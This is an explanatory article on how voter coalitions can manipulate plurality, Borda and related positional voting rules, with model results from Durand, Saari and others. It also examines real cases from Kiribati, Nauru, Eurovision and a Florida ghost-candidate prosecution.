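Persuading or bribing voters takes time or money. An outside party may need less of either to organise a coalitional manipulation, in which it finds voters who already want the front-runner to lose and tells them how to fill in their ballots. No reasonable voting rule rules this out. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, if at least three candidates can win, every rule except a dictatorship has elections in which even a single voter gains by misreporting. Rules differ in how often a group can gain this way and how many members it needs.

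### Compromising and burying

A voter compromises by ranking an acceptable candidate with a better chance of winning above a favourite, and buries a rival by ranking it last, below candidates the voter likes even less. Plurality rewards only compromising, because nothing below first place counts. The Borda count rewards both, and with four or more candidates a voter can do both on one ballot. For example, if a voter's true ranking is X, T, R, Y and the group wants T to beat R, submitting T, X, Y, R raises T's lead over R on that ballot from one point to three.

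In the drinks election (six ACB ballots, five BCA and four CBA), A wins under plurality with 6 votes to B's 5 and C's 4, although the other nine voters all rank A last. If two of the CBA voters compromise by putting B first, B wins with 7 votes, and both prefer B to A. If three of the BCA voters instead put C first, C wins by 7 votes to 6, and all three prefer C to A.

The nine voters agree that A should lose but disagree on which drink should win instead. If each group tries to accommodate the other, all five BCA voters put C first and all four CBA voters put B first, so C gets 5 votes, B gets 4 and A still wins. An organiser can prevent this by announcing which drink to support.

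Under plurality, a coalition can elect a given candidate if more voters prefer that candidate to the winner than rank the winner first. In the drinks election, nine voters prefer B to A and only six rank A first, so a coalition can elect B. A plurality winner who loses any head-to-head contest is therefore vulnerable, because a majority prefers the other candidate and fewer than half the voters can have ranked the winner first.

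Under Borda, C wins the drinks election with 19 points to B's 14 and A's 12, and no coalition can improve on that result for its members. The five BCA voters prefer B to C, but they already rank B first, so they can only bury C by voting BAC. Each such ballot moves a point from C to A. After four of them, A has 16 points, C 15 and B 14, so A, the group's last choice, wins. The six ACB voters can bury C below B, but A stays at 12 points, and three such ballots elect B, the drink they like least.

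Burying can succeed when the front-runner's lead is smaller. Suppose a campaign persuades three of the ACB voters to rank B above C, which makes B the Borda winner. The remaining voters then have two ways to reverse this result.

| Ballots submitted after the campaign | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 12 | 17 | 16 | B wins |
| Two CBA voters bury B and vote CAB | 14 | 15 | 16 | C wins |
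| Two ACB voters compromise and vote CAB | 10 | 17 | 18 | C wins |
| All four CBA voters bury B and vote CAB | 16 | 13 | 16 | A and C tie |

Everyone who misreports in the second and third rows prefers C to B. In the last row, too many voters misreport, which lifts A into a tie. An organiser can safely recruit as many extra supporters as possible under plurality, but sometimes has to limit how many voters misreport under Borda.

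### How concentrated opinion has to be

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) measures how often a successful coalition exists. It counts an election as manipulable if a group of voters of any size can misreport their rankings and elect a candidate they all prefer to the original winner. By this definition, the drinks election is manipulable under plurality but not under Borda.

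The elections come from the Perturbed Culture model, which Williamson and Sargent introduced in 1967. Each voter independently adopts one reference ranking, 1, 2, ..., m, with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking uniformly at random. A higher θ means more concentrated opinion. With 10,000 voters, five candidates and θ = 0.3, about 3,000 voters adopt the reference ranking and the other 7,000 are spread evenly over all 120 rankings. In a large electorate, candidate 1 almost certainly wins under both rules if everyone votes sincerely.

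Each rule has a critical value of θ. As the electorate grows, the probability that the election is manipulable approaches 1 below this value and 0 above it. By the law of large numbers, the share of voters with each ranking in a large electorate is almost certainly close to its expected value, so an attack that succeeds comfortably in the expected profile succeeds in nearly every random profile.

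Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, derived the critical value of θ for plurality and showed that the probability of a manipulable profile approaches 0 or 1 exponentially fast as voters are added. In simulations with four candidates and a million profiles per point, the share of manipulable profiles fell more steeply around θ = 0.2 as the electorate grew. At the critical value, the share seemed to settle between 0 and 1, but this remains a conjecture.

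The plurality value follows from the test above. Candidate 1 is first on all the reference ballots and on one random ballot in m, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/m. Half the random voters, a share of (1 − θ)/2, prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1. If they all vote for candidate 2, they win when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m,

which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

Under Borda, the same group does best by ranking candidate 2 first and candidate 1 last. Adding up the expected score one rival at a time gives candidate 1, per voter,

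(1 − θ)/2 + θ + (m − 2)[(1 − θ)/3 + θ].

The terms before the bracket come from voters who rank candidate 1 above candidate 2. The bracket is the share of voters who rank candidate 1 above any given other candidate. When the coalition ranks candidate 1 last, these are the reference voters and the third of the random voters whose sincere ballots rank candidate 1 above both of the others.

Candidate 2 gets

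(1 − θ)/2 + (m − 2)[2(1 − θ)/3 + θ].

The coalition, half of the random voters, ranks candidate 2 first. For any candidate j other than 1 and 2, another sixth of the random voters rank candidate 1 above candidate 2 and candidate 2 above j, so two thirds of the random voters rank candidate 2 above j. Candidate 2's score exceeds candidate 1's when (m − 2)(1 − θ)/3 > θ, or θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1).

| Candidates | Plurality: critical θ | Borda: critical θ |
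|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Very many | approaches 0.33 | approaches 1 |

With five candidates and θ between 0.23 and 0.50, a large plurality election is almost never manipulable and a large Borda election almost always is. In the electorate of 10,000 with θ = 0.3, candidate 1 has about 4,400 votes under plurality. Only 3,500 people prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1, so they can't elect candidate 2 even if they all cooperate. Under Borda, candidate 1 leads candidate 2 by about 3,000 points, but the same 3,500 people can change the margin by 7,000 points, which puts candidate 2 ahead by 4,000.

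Borda does worse here because the reference voters rank candidate 2 directly below candidate 1, so each adds only one point to candidate 1's lead over candidate 2. A coalition member changes that lead by (2m − 4)/3 points on average, which is 2 points with five candidates and more than 5 with ten. Under plurality, a reference voter adds one vote to the lead, and a coalition member can change it by at most one vote.

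The same arithmetic gives the smallest coalition that can succeed. Candidate 1's expected lead over candidate 2 is θn votes under plurality and θn points under Borda. A plurality organiser therefore needs about θn people who prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1 but rank somebody else first. A Borda organiser can recruit voters who rank candidate 2 directly above candidate 1. Each can change the margin by m − 2 points, so θn/(m − 2) people are enough. With 10,000 voters, five candidates and θ = 0.1, the coalition needs about 1,000 people under plurality and 334 under Borda.

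A Borda coalition also has to keep other candidates from overtaking candidate 2, which sometimes requires its members to vote differently. In Durand's proof, if θ is at most ⅓, one part of the coalition lists the remaining candidates in one order and the other part lists them in reverse. With ten candidates and θ below about 0.05, the full coalition can't succeed if all its members cast the same ballot, because whichever candidate they rank second would beat candidate 2. Plurality coalitions never have this problem, since all their members can follow the same instruction.

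Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, removes most of Borda's weakness in the model. Its critical value is 0.25 for any election with three or more candidates. With ten, that is slightly better than plurality's 0.29 and far better than Borda's 0.73.

### Does the model predict real elections?

Durand tested these predictions on two collections of rankings with three to eleven candidates. One has 11,215 profiles built from Netflix users' film ratings, with 1,000 to 91,880 voters each. The other has 10,044 profiles based on political elections collected by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform, with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. The profiles are slightly altered copies of 2,243 Netflix profiles and 162 elections, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated profiles would.

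With five candidates, the predicted ranking of the rules closely matched the observed one in both collections, and Borda was manipulable more often than plurality. In the Netflix data, Borda was already more vulnerable than plurality with three candidates and became more so as the number of candidates grew. The political elections were much less manipulable overall, but the order of the rules was very similar. The Alternative Vote was manipulable in only about 4 per cent of the profiles in each collection.

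The agreement is impressive for a model that ranks the rules using only the number of candidates. It is less convincing for the political elections than for the film ratings, because many voters in the elections ranked only some of the candidates, and Durand filled in the missing places at random. Those places count under Borda but not under plurality.

The size of the gap between the two rules also depends on the assumption that all of candidate 1's reference supporters agree on who comes second. If they instead rank candidate 1 first and the others at random, each adds m/2 points on average to candidate 1's Borda lead over any given rival, rather than one point over candidate 2. The critical value for Borda then becomes 2(m − 2)/(5m − 4), while the plurality value stays the same.

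| Candidates | Plurality | Borda: supporters agree on second place | Borda: supporters rank the rest at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

Borda is still easier to manipulate than plurality, but only slightly. A Borda front-runner is most vulnerable when one rival is every voter's second choice, which can happen when two similar candidates lead the field.

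The model also leaves out the situation that makes plurality vulnerable in the drinks election. In a large Perturbed Culture electorate, candidate 1 beats every rival head to head, so plurality almost never elects a candidate who would lose to a rival head to head. The definition of manipulability also assumes that voters outside the coalition don't respond. If candidate 1's supporters answered a Borda attack by ranking candidate 2 last, each of their ballots would give candidate 1 a lead of m − 1 points over candidate 2 instead of one point. Durand acknowledges that critics may also doubt whether a coalition can coordinate when nothing binds its members to their promises. An organiser may be able to coordinate the members but can't check how they vote in a secret ballot.

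### Small groups

The coalitions in the model can include up to half of the electorate. Saari's 1990 essay *Susceptibility to manipulation* considers groups that make up only a tiny share of the electorate, and it ranks the rules very differently. It concludes that Borda is the least susceptible scoring rule with three candidates, and that plurality and veto are the most susceptible with any number of candidates.

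In Saari's measure, a small group tries to reverse the order of two candidates by ranking the target first and the rival last, while everybody else votes sincerely. The measure treats all divisions of the electorate among the possible rankings as equally likely, and does the same for all kinds of members who have something to gain. A rule's susceptibility is the share of profiles in which the group succeeds. This share depends on how far the group's ballots move the margin and how often the two candidates are close enough for that shift to reverse their order. Saari argues that Borda gives each member more influence but produces fewer close contests, and that with three candidates the second effect is stronger.

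The three-candidate calculation is wrong, however. If the only voters willing to misreport already rank the target first, they can't gain anything by misreporting under plurality. Yet Saari's formula for this case gives them more influence on the margin under plurality than under Borda.

The comparison can be redone from Saari's own assumptions. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, a member who ranks the target second can add a full point to its margin under plurality, and one who ranks it first can add nothing. Under Borda, either can add half a point. The average is the same, so the rules differ only in how often contests are close. If first place is instead worth 1, second place u and last place −1, that frequency is proportional to (5 − u²)/(9 − u²), which is 5/9 for Borda and 1/2 for plurality. Small groups should therefore succeed about 11 per cent more often under Borda.

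With more candidates, the comparison starts to favour Borda. The next table shows the effect of one group member divided by the standard deviation of the margin on one random ballot, assuming that voters choose their rankings independently and at random. The average member is a randomly chosen voter who prefers the target to the rival. The best member is one whose sincere ballot leaves the most room for misreporting.

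| Candidates | Average member: plurality | Average member: Borda | Best member: plurality | Best member: Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

A small group's chance of reversing the two candidates is proportional to these figures. A group of average members does slightly better under Borda with three or four candidates and better under plurality with five or more. An organiser who can select the members does better under plurality in every row. The best recruits under plurality are voters who prefer the target to the rival but rank somebody else first, while the best recruits under Borda are voters who rank the target directly above the rival.

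Saari's claim for Borda was limited to three candidates. According to the essay, the least susceptible rule with four candidates is 2-approval, which gives one point to each voter's top two candidates, and with five it is the rule with points (2, 2, 1, 0, 0). These rules are less susceptible because many sincere ballots already give the target the largest possible lead over the rival. Of the six ways to place the target above the rival among four positions, four put the target in the top two and the rival in the bottom two, so under 2-approval those voters can't increase the margin by lying. Under Borda, only a voter who ranks the target first and the rival last has nothing to gain.

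With five or more candidates, Borda can resist small groups better than plurality and still be more vulnerable to large ones. Saari expected this contrast, reasoning that a large, well-coordinated group benefits mainly from how much each member can do. The source of the front-runner's lead also matters. Among random voters, the lead arises by chance, and typical Borda leads are large in points. In Durand's model, the lead comes from voters who agree on the whole ranking and each give the front-runner only one Borda point more than the closest rival.

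The front-runner's lead also determines how the necessary coalition grows with the electorate. Pritchard and Wilson show that when voters choose their rankings at random, the winning margin and the smallest successful coalition both typically grow with the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate 100 times as large needs a coalition only about ten times as large. If a fixed share of voters supports the same reference ranking, as in Perturbed Culture, the coalition must grow in proportion to the electorate.

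Saari also proves that any scoring rule can look best under suitable assumptions about who misreports. For example, with three candidates, plurality is immune if only the target's first-place supporters are willing to lie. Veto is immune if only voters who rank the target second and the rival last are willing to lie, because they already vote against the rival.

### How many honest votes a lie can replace

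*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* looks at the worst case, so it needs no assumptions about how opinions are distributed. It compares a voter who lies with the same voter telling the truth, joined by like-minded people who cast the same honest ballot. A voting rule's manipulation leverage is the number of extra honest ballots that guarantees the voter a result at least as good as the best lie would.

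For plurality, the leverage is half of n − 1, rounded up, where n is the number of voters. Suppose seven of fifteen voters rank A first, seven rank B first and one votes CBA, with ties broken in favour of A. The last voter can make B win by putting B first. Extra honest CBA ballots don't help B, so they can improve the result for this voter only by making C win. One misreported ballot is therefore worth seven extra honest ones, because six would only produce a three-way tie, which A wins.

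For Borda with m candidates, the leverage is m − 2 regardless of the number of voters, so it is only 1 with three candidates. Each added honest copy of a ballot adds at least one point to a candidate's margin over anyone ranked lower on it. Misreporting the ballot can increase that margin by at most m − 2 points, so m − 2 added honest copies always increase it by at least as much.

An organiser can use these figures to choose between coaching people to vote tactically and bringing more supporters to the polls. Under Borda with three candidates, one extra honest supporter is always at least as useful as one lie, but under plurality the right lie can help as much as adding honest supporters equal to nearly half the electorate. Tactical instructions can also lose a party support, as happened in Australia when parties issued tactical how-to-vote cards and their own voters punished them.

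Plurality does better than Borda on this measure when there are few voters and many candidates. On a committee of five choosing among ten applicants, the leverage is 2 for plurality and 8 for Borda. In large electorates, no other rule can improve on Borda. The paper proves that any rule that treats voters equally and allows every candidate to win has a leverage of at least m − 2 for some size of electorate. Leverage is a worst-case measure, so it does not measure how often a voter could use such a lie, or what a large coalition could do.

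### Groups that do not know how the others will vote

All the coalitions so far know everybody's ballot. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, study groups whose members know only each other's preferences. Such a group can still work out which candidates might win if it votes honestly and which might win if it lies. A lie is an obvious manipulation in either of two cases:

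- honesty leaves open a result that every member considers worse than anything that could happen after the lie;
- the lie makes possible a result that every member considers better than anything that could happen after honest voting.

Under plurality, the smallest group that can have an obvious manipulation is half the electorate, rounded up. In the drinks election, any eight of the nine voters who rank A last are enough. If they vote honestly, their votes split between B and C, and A wins if the other seven people all choose it. If all eight put B first, B has a majority and wins however the others vote. All eight prefer B to A, so they can see without a poll that the lie protects them from A winning.

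The same voters don't need that protection under Borda. If all nine vote honestly, their ballots alone give B 14 points and C 13, while the other six voters can give A at most 12. A can't win, and the nine disagree about whether B or C should, so they have no obvious way to gain as a group by misreporting.

Arribillaga and colleagues prove that under Borda with four voters and three candidates, no group of any size has an obvious manipulation. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, this holds exactly when second place is worth at least ½ and less than ⅔. Borda gives second place ½, the lowest value that qualifies. Under plurality, a group of two of the four voters can have an obvious manipulation.

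## What has happened when positional rules were used under outside pressure?

Voters can coordinate their rankings most easily in a small body whose members know each other. In 1991, two factions in the parliament of Kiribati, a Pacific island state, coordinated their rankings in a contest that decided who could run for president. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) gives the full count.

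### Kiribati's presidential nominations

Each of the 41 members ranked four of the eight candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The four candidates with the most points went on to a national election under plurality. Because the four candidates a member left out all got no points, this was a shortened Borda count, although Reilly calls it a pure one.

Four groups each put up two candidates. The government's supporters and a group of independents called Waaki ae Boou held 28 seats between them, according to the encyclopedia article *1991 Kiribati presidential election*, and agreed to exchange preferences. The table shows the result and two recounts of the same ballots, one using Nauru's points (1, ½, ⅓, ¼) and one using only first places. The top four in each count are in bold.

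| Candidate | Group | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th places | Actual points | Nauru's points | First places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | Government | 16, 1, 0, 11 | **78** | **19.3** | **16** |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12, 2, 1, 13 | **69** | **16.6** | **12** |
| Boanareke | Government | 0, 14, 13, 0 | **68** | **11.3** | 0 |
| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0, 11, 13, 4 | **63** | 10.8 | 0 |
| Tito | Opposition | 10, 3, 2, 0 | 53 | **12.2** | **10** |
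| Bamatang | Opposition | 0, 9, 1, 3 | 32 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0, 1, 11, 0 | 25 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3, 0, 0, 10 | 22 | 5.5 | **3** |

Teannaki and Teiwaki, the alliance's real candidates, together got 28 first places, one for each seat the alliance held. Boanareke and Tinga were placeholders who did not campaign for the presidency afterwards, yet they took 25 of the 41 second places and 26 of the third places. Tito, the opposition leader, had the third-highest number of first places but few lower places, and he did not make the presidential ballot.

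Reilly reports that Tito and Tentoa were among the country's more popular politicians and that their exclusion surprised many voters. Howard Van Trease, whose study Reilly draws on, criticised the system for "eliminating popular candidates through backroom political manoeuvering". Tito won the next presidential election, in 1994, which supports the claim that he was popular.

The votes are on record, but the members' sincere rankings are not, so it is uncertain whether Tito would have won a place without the agreement. Very few members would have had to vote differently for Tito to win one. If two who ranked Tinga second had put Tito there instead, Tito would have had 59 points and Tinga 57.

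The recounts exaggerate the difference between the rules, because the alliance would have voted differently under another rule. A better comparison is how large a bloc must be to fill all four places however everyone else votes. The bloc can rotate its candidates through the four positions, so that each averages 2½ points per ballot. The other members can all give 4 points to the same rival. A bloc with a share x of the votes therefore succeeds if 2½x > 4(1 − x), which requires more than 8/13 of the votes, or about 62 per cent. The threshold is 66 per cent with Nauru's points and 80 per cent if only first places count.

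With 68 per cent, the alliance could have kept Tito out under Nauru's points too, although some of its members would have had to put a placeholder first to be safe against a united opposition. If only first places had counted, Tito's ten supporters could have guaranteed him a nomination, because four other candidates would each have needed at least ten of the remaining 31 votes to keep him out.

In the plurality election that followed, one of the placeholders, Tinga, may have hurt his own side. Teannaki beat Teiwaki by 10,123 votes to 9,162, and Tinga, Teiwaki's ally, took 1,581. The encyclopedia article concludes that Teiwaki lost the presidency because Tinga ran. But if all of Tinga's voters had chosen between the two leaders, Teiwaki would have needed about 80 per cent of them to win. More than a quarter of them lived on the island of Nikunau, where Tinga came first, and may have voted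 for him out of local loyalty.

Kiribati abandoned the points system in 2002. ACE Project's *Comparative Data* describes a two-round voting procedure in which each member has one vote.

### Nauru's steeper points

Nauru has used its own points system since 1971, when Desmond Dowdall, the Secretary for Justice, persuaded the cabinet to replace the Alternative Vote with a system that was easier to count. Voters must rank every candidate, and at the time of Reilly's study each district elected two or four members.

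The next table shows what a candidate gains by moving up a ballot with ten candidates, as a percentage of the difference between first and last place.

| Move | Plurality | Nauru | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 100% | 56% | 11% |
| Third to second | 0% | 19% | 11% |
| Fourth to third | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Tenth to ninth | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Tenth to second | 0% | 44% | 89% |

Under Nauru's rule, moving a candidate from second place to first adds more points than moving them up the eight places from last to second, so a campaign should first look for voters who already rank its candidate second, as it would under plurality. Burying a rival still works, but moving them from second place to last hurts them half as much as it would under the Borda count.

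Random errors also affect Nauru's rule more than Borda but less than plurality. When two adjacent candidates, chosen at random, swap places on a ten-candidate ballot, the correlation between the old and new points falls by an average of 4.6 per cent under Nauru's rule, compared with 12.3 per cent under plurality and 1.2 per cent under Borda.

Points in Nauru decline more slowly than exponentially, although Reilly calls the decline exponential and International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* repeats the description. On this ballot, the difference in points between the last two places is 1/45 of the difference between the first two. If points halved at every place, it would be 1/256.

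Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting in Nauru's general elections, but also "precious little evidence for its absence". Comparing Nauru with Kiribati can't show whether steeper points discourage manipulation, because the electorates also differ. Most districts in Nauru have a few hundred voters and no formal parties to organise them, while Kiribati's 41 members belonged to groups that could agree on how to vote.

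### Eurovision's points

In the Eurovision Song Contest, viewers in each country vote for individual songs. The ten songs with the most votes get from 12 points down to 1, and a professional jury in each country awards a second set of points on the same scale. The Eurovisionworld page *Eurovision 2026 Grand Final* lists 25 finalists and 35 participating countries, plus an online vote for the rest of the world. Each country's public vote works like a single ranked ballot in the final score, but an outsider changes that ballot by adding votes for one song, as under plurality.

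The number of votes a song needs to rise depends on the gaps between the songs' vote totals, while the points it gains by rising are fixed. Suppose 12,000 viewers in one country each cast one vote, spread over 24 songs. The leading song has 750 votes, the second 700, the tenth 520 and the eleventh 500. The table shows how many extra votes a song needs to rise, and how many supporters it would take to cast them if each used one payment method and cast the maximum number of votes, which is 20 under the 2025 rules and 10 under the 2026 rules.

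| Rise | Points gained | Extra votes | Supporters with 20 votes | Supporters with 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh to tenth | 1 | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| Second to first | 2 | 51 | 3 | 6 |
| Eleventh to first | 12 | 251 | 13 | 26 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a small, motivated group can matter when votes are spread thinly. If the leader had 5,000 votes instead, moving from second to first could take thousands of votes and would still earn only 2 more points. Once a song is first in a country, further votes there earn nothing. Israel received over 33 per cent of Spain's public vote in 2025, according to coverage linked by ESCplus España's *Eurovisión plantea eliminar definitivamente las llamadas y los SMS del televoto* (2026), but any share could earn at most 12 points there. A campaign therefore earns more points by winning narrowly in many countries than by winning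 overwhelmingly in a few.

### The 2025 dispute and the new rules

Israel won the 2025 Eurovision public vote, as The Jerusalem Post's *Eurovision boss rules out new vote on Israel's participation* notes, and finished second overall. The juries placed its song 15th, according to IsraelInfo's *Израиль вынудил «Евровидение» радикально изменить правила голосования*. The Journal's *Major changes to Eurovision voting as organisers aim to head off vote* reports that an Israeli government agency had paid for advertisements aimed at the public vote.

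The advertising is well documented, but its effect is not. A gap between juries and viewers can come from advertising, political sympathy or different tastes in music. Measuring the effect would require each country's vote totals and an estimate of what they would have been without the campaign. In a statement published by ESCXTRA, the contest's director, Martin Green, maintained that 2025 had produced "a valid and robust result".

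The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which organises the contest, nevertheless changed the rules for 2026. It cut the maximum number of votes per payment method from 20 to 10 to encourage viewers to support more songs (Eurovisionworld). It also barred broadcasters and artists from taking part in third-party campaigns that could influence the vote, including those by governments, according to Aussievision, an Australian fan site. The other measures include better detection of coordinated voting (EBU, 2025).

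The EBU also brought larger juries back to the semi-finals. This reduces the weight of a mobilised public vote but gives influence to jurors, who can also coordinate. According to ESCXTRA, the EBU detected irregular voting by six juries in 2022.

Israel came second again at Eurovision in 2026, with 220 points from the public and 123 from the juries, according to Ynetnews' *'Second place is a win for us'* (2026). It fell from first to second in the public vote and rose to eighth with the juries. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that viewers in six countries still gave it the maximum 12 points.

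The new limits may have contributed to the lower place in the public vote, but the songs and the voting countries had also changed. *Bulgaria Wins Eurovision 2026 as Israel Takes Second* (2026), from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that five broadcasters, including Spain's, boycotted the contest. It also reports that the EBU formally warned Israel's broadcaster, so the dispute over promotion continued after the new rules were introduced.

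The 2026 result also wasn't close enough to test the lower limit. Bulgaria won both the jury and public votes, as Al-Monitor (2026) reports, and beat Israel by 516 points to 343. A song that overtakes its rival to move from second to first gains 2 points, and the rival loses 2. Even if Israel had overtaken Bulgaria this way in all 35 public votes open to it, the 173-point gap would have shrunk by only 140 points.

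### A proposal to make viewers rank three songs

The EBU is considering a larger change. In August 2026, ntv's *ESC-Publikumsvoting soll komplett umgekrempelt werden* (2026) reported a plan to prevent mobilised mass voting for single countries by making viewers choose three favourites. Aussievision's *Eurovision could introduce major changes to public voting by 2028* (2026) describes a proposal, sent to broadcasters in December, that would let each viewer submit one ranking, with 12, 10 and 8 points for the top three places. Broadcasters have until 8 January 2027 to respond, and the EBU has not confirmed the change.

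Suppose the 12,000 viewers in the earlier example each rank three songs. They award 360,000 points in total, an average of 15,000 per song. If the leader is again 50 per cent above the average and the campaign's song is at the average, the campaign has to make up 7,500 points. Each supporter can contribute only 12, so the campaign needs 626 supporters to take first place, compared with 26 under the 2026 rules.

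Most of the increase comes from allowing each person only one submission. If everyone had a single vote for one song, the campaign would need 251 people. Making everyone split their points among three songs multiplies that number by about 2½, because a supporter can give the target only 12 of the 30 points.

Under the proposal, an organiser could still tell supporters to give their 10 and 8 points to songs with no chance of winning, much as the alliance in Kiribati gave its second and third places to placeholders. Supporters would have to spread these points across several weak songs, or one of those songs might become a serious contender.

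### A planted candidate in Florida

Under plurality, an outsider can help one candidate by paying another to split the opposing vote. A jury heard a case about such a scheme after the 2020 election in Florida's Senate District 37. The Democratic incumbent, José Javier Rodríguez, lost to the Republican Ileana Garcia by 32 votes. Alex Rodriguez, who had no party and shared the incumbent's surname, received more than 6,000 votes, according to NBC Miami.

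Prosecutors accused Frank Artiles, a former Republican state senator, of recruiting Alex Rodriguez to draw votes from the incumbent. WLRN (2024) reports that the case concerned $44,000 in payments. Alex Rodriguez pleaded guilty in 2021 and agreed to cooperate, according to Floodlight's *Florida GOP operative admits role in ‘ghost’ candidate scheme*. Artiles pleaded not guilty.

In September 2024, the jury found Artiles guilty of making excessive campaign contributions, conspiring to make them and procuring a false candidate oath. It acquitted him on a fourth count. The judge sentenced him to 60 days in jail and five years' probation but withheld adjudication, as Local 10's *Former Sen. Frank Artiles gets jail, probation after guilty verdict* (2024) reports. In Florida, withholding adjudication means the court does not enter a formal conviction. The judge suspended the sentence pending an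 appeal, which Artiles's lawyers filed the following month, according to Florida Politics' *Frank Artiles appeals conviction in ‘ghost candidate’ case*.

The verdict establishes illegal payments and a false oath, but not that the scheme changed the winner. Floodlight's *‘They stole an election’; Former Florida senator convicted in ‘ghost candidates’ scandal* reports that a prosecutor told the jury "they stole an election". But the trial evidence dealt largely with campaign contributions, according to the Miami Herald.

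The scheme quite possibly decided the election. If 6,000 of Alex Rodriguez's voters had instead chosen between the two main candidates, the incumbent would have needed 3,017 of them to win. If most had skipped the contest, the incumbent would have needed a lead of 33 votes among the rest. But plurality ballots don't record second choices, so the official count can't show whether the scheme changed the result.

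Under the Borda count, running the same candidate could have backfired, because he would have increased the incumbent's lead on every ballot that ranked him below the incumbent and above Garcia.

### Why these cases do not show how common interference is

A few known scandals can't establish how often interference happens, because that would require a representative sample of elections and a reliable way to detect interference in each. Investigators are also more likely to look closely at a contest decided by 32 votes than at one decided by 20,000, even if somebody planted a candidate in both. The Miami Herald reports that Artiles also recruited a candidate in District 39 to help another Republican, but schemes that never lead to an investigation are much harder to count.

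Some methods of interference leave more evidence than others. Payments to a candidate can appear in bank records, and an agreement among 41 politicians can show up in a count that lists every position. If a campaign quietly persuades voters to move a candidate from fifth place to third, the ballots look the same as if the voters had changed their minds on their own.

Plurality is also far more widely used than the Borda count, so it would produce more scandals even if elections under both rules attracted interference at the same rate. Even for Kiribati, the evidence is limited, because Reilly gives a nomination count for only one of the six presidential elections held there between 1982 and 1998.
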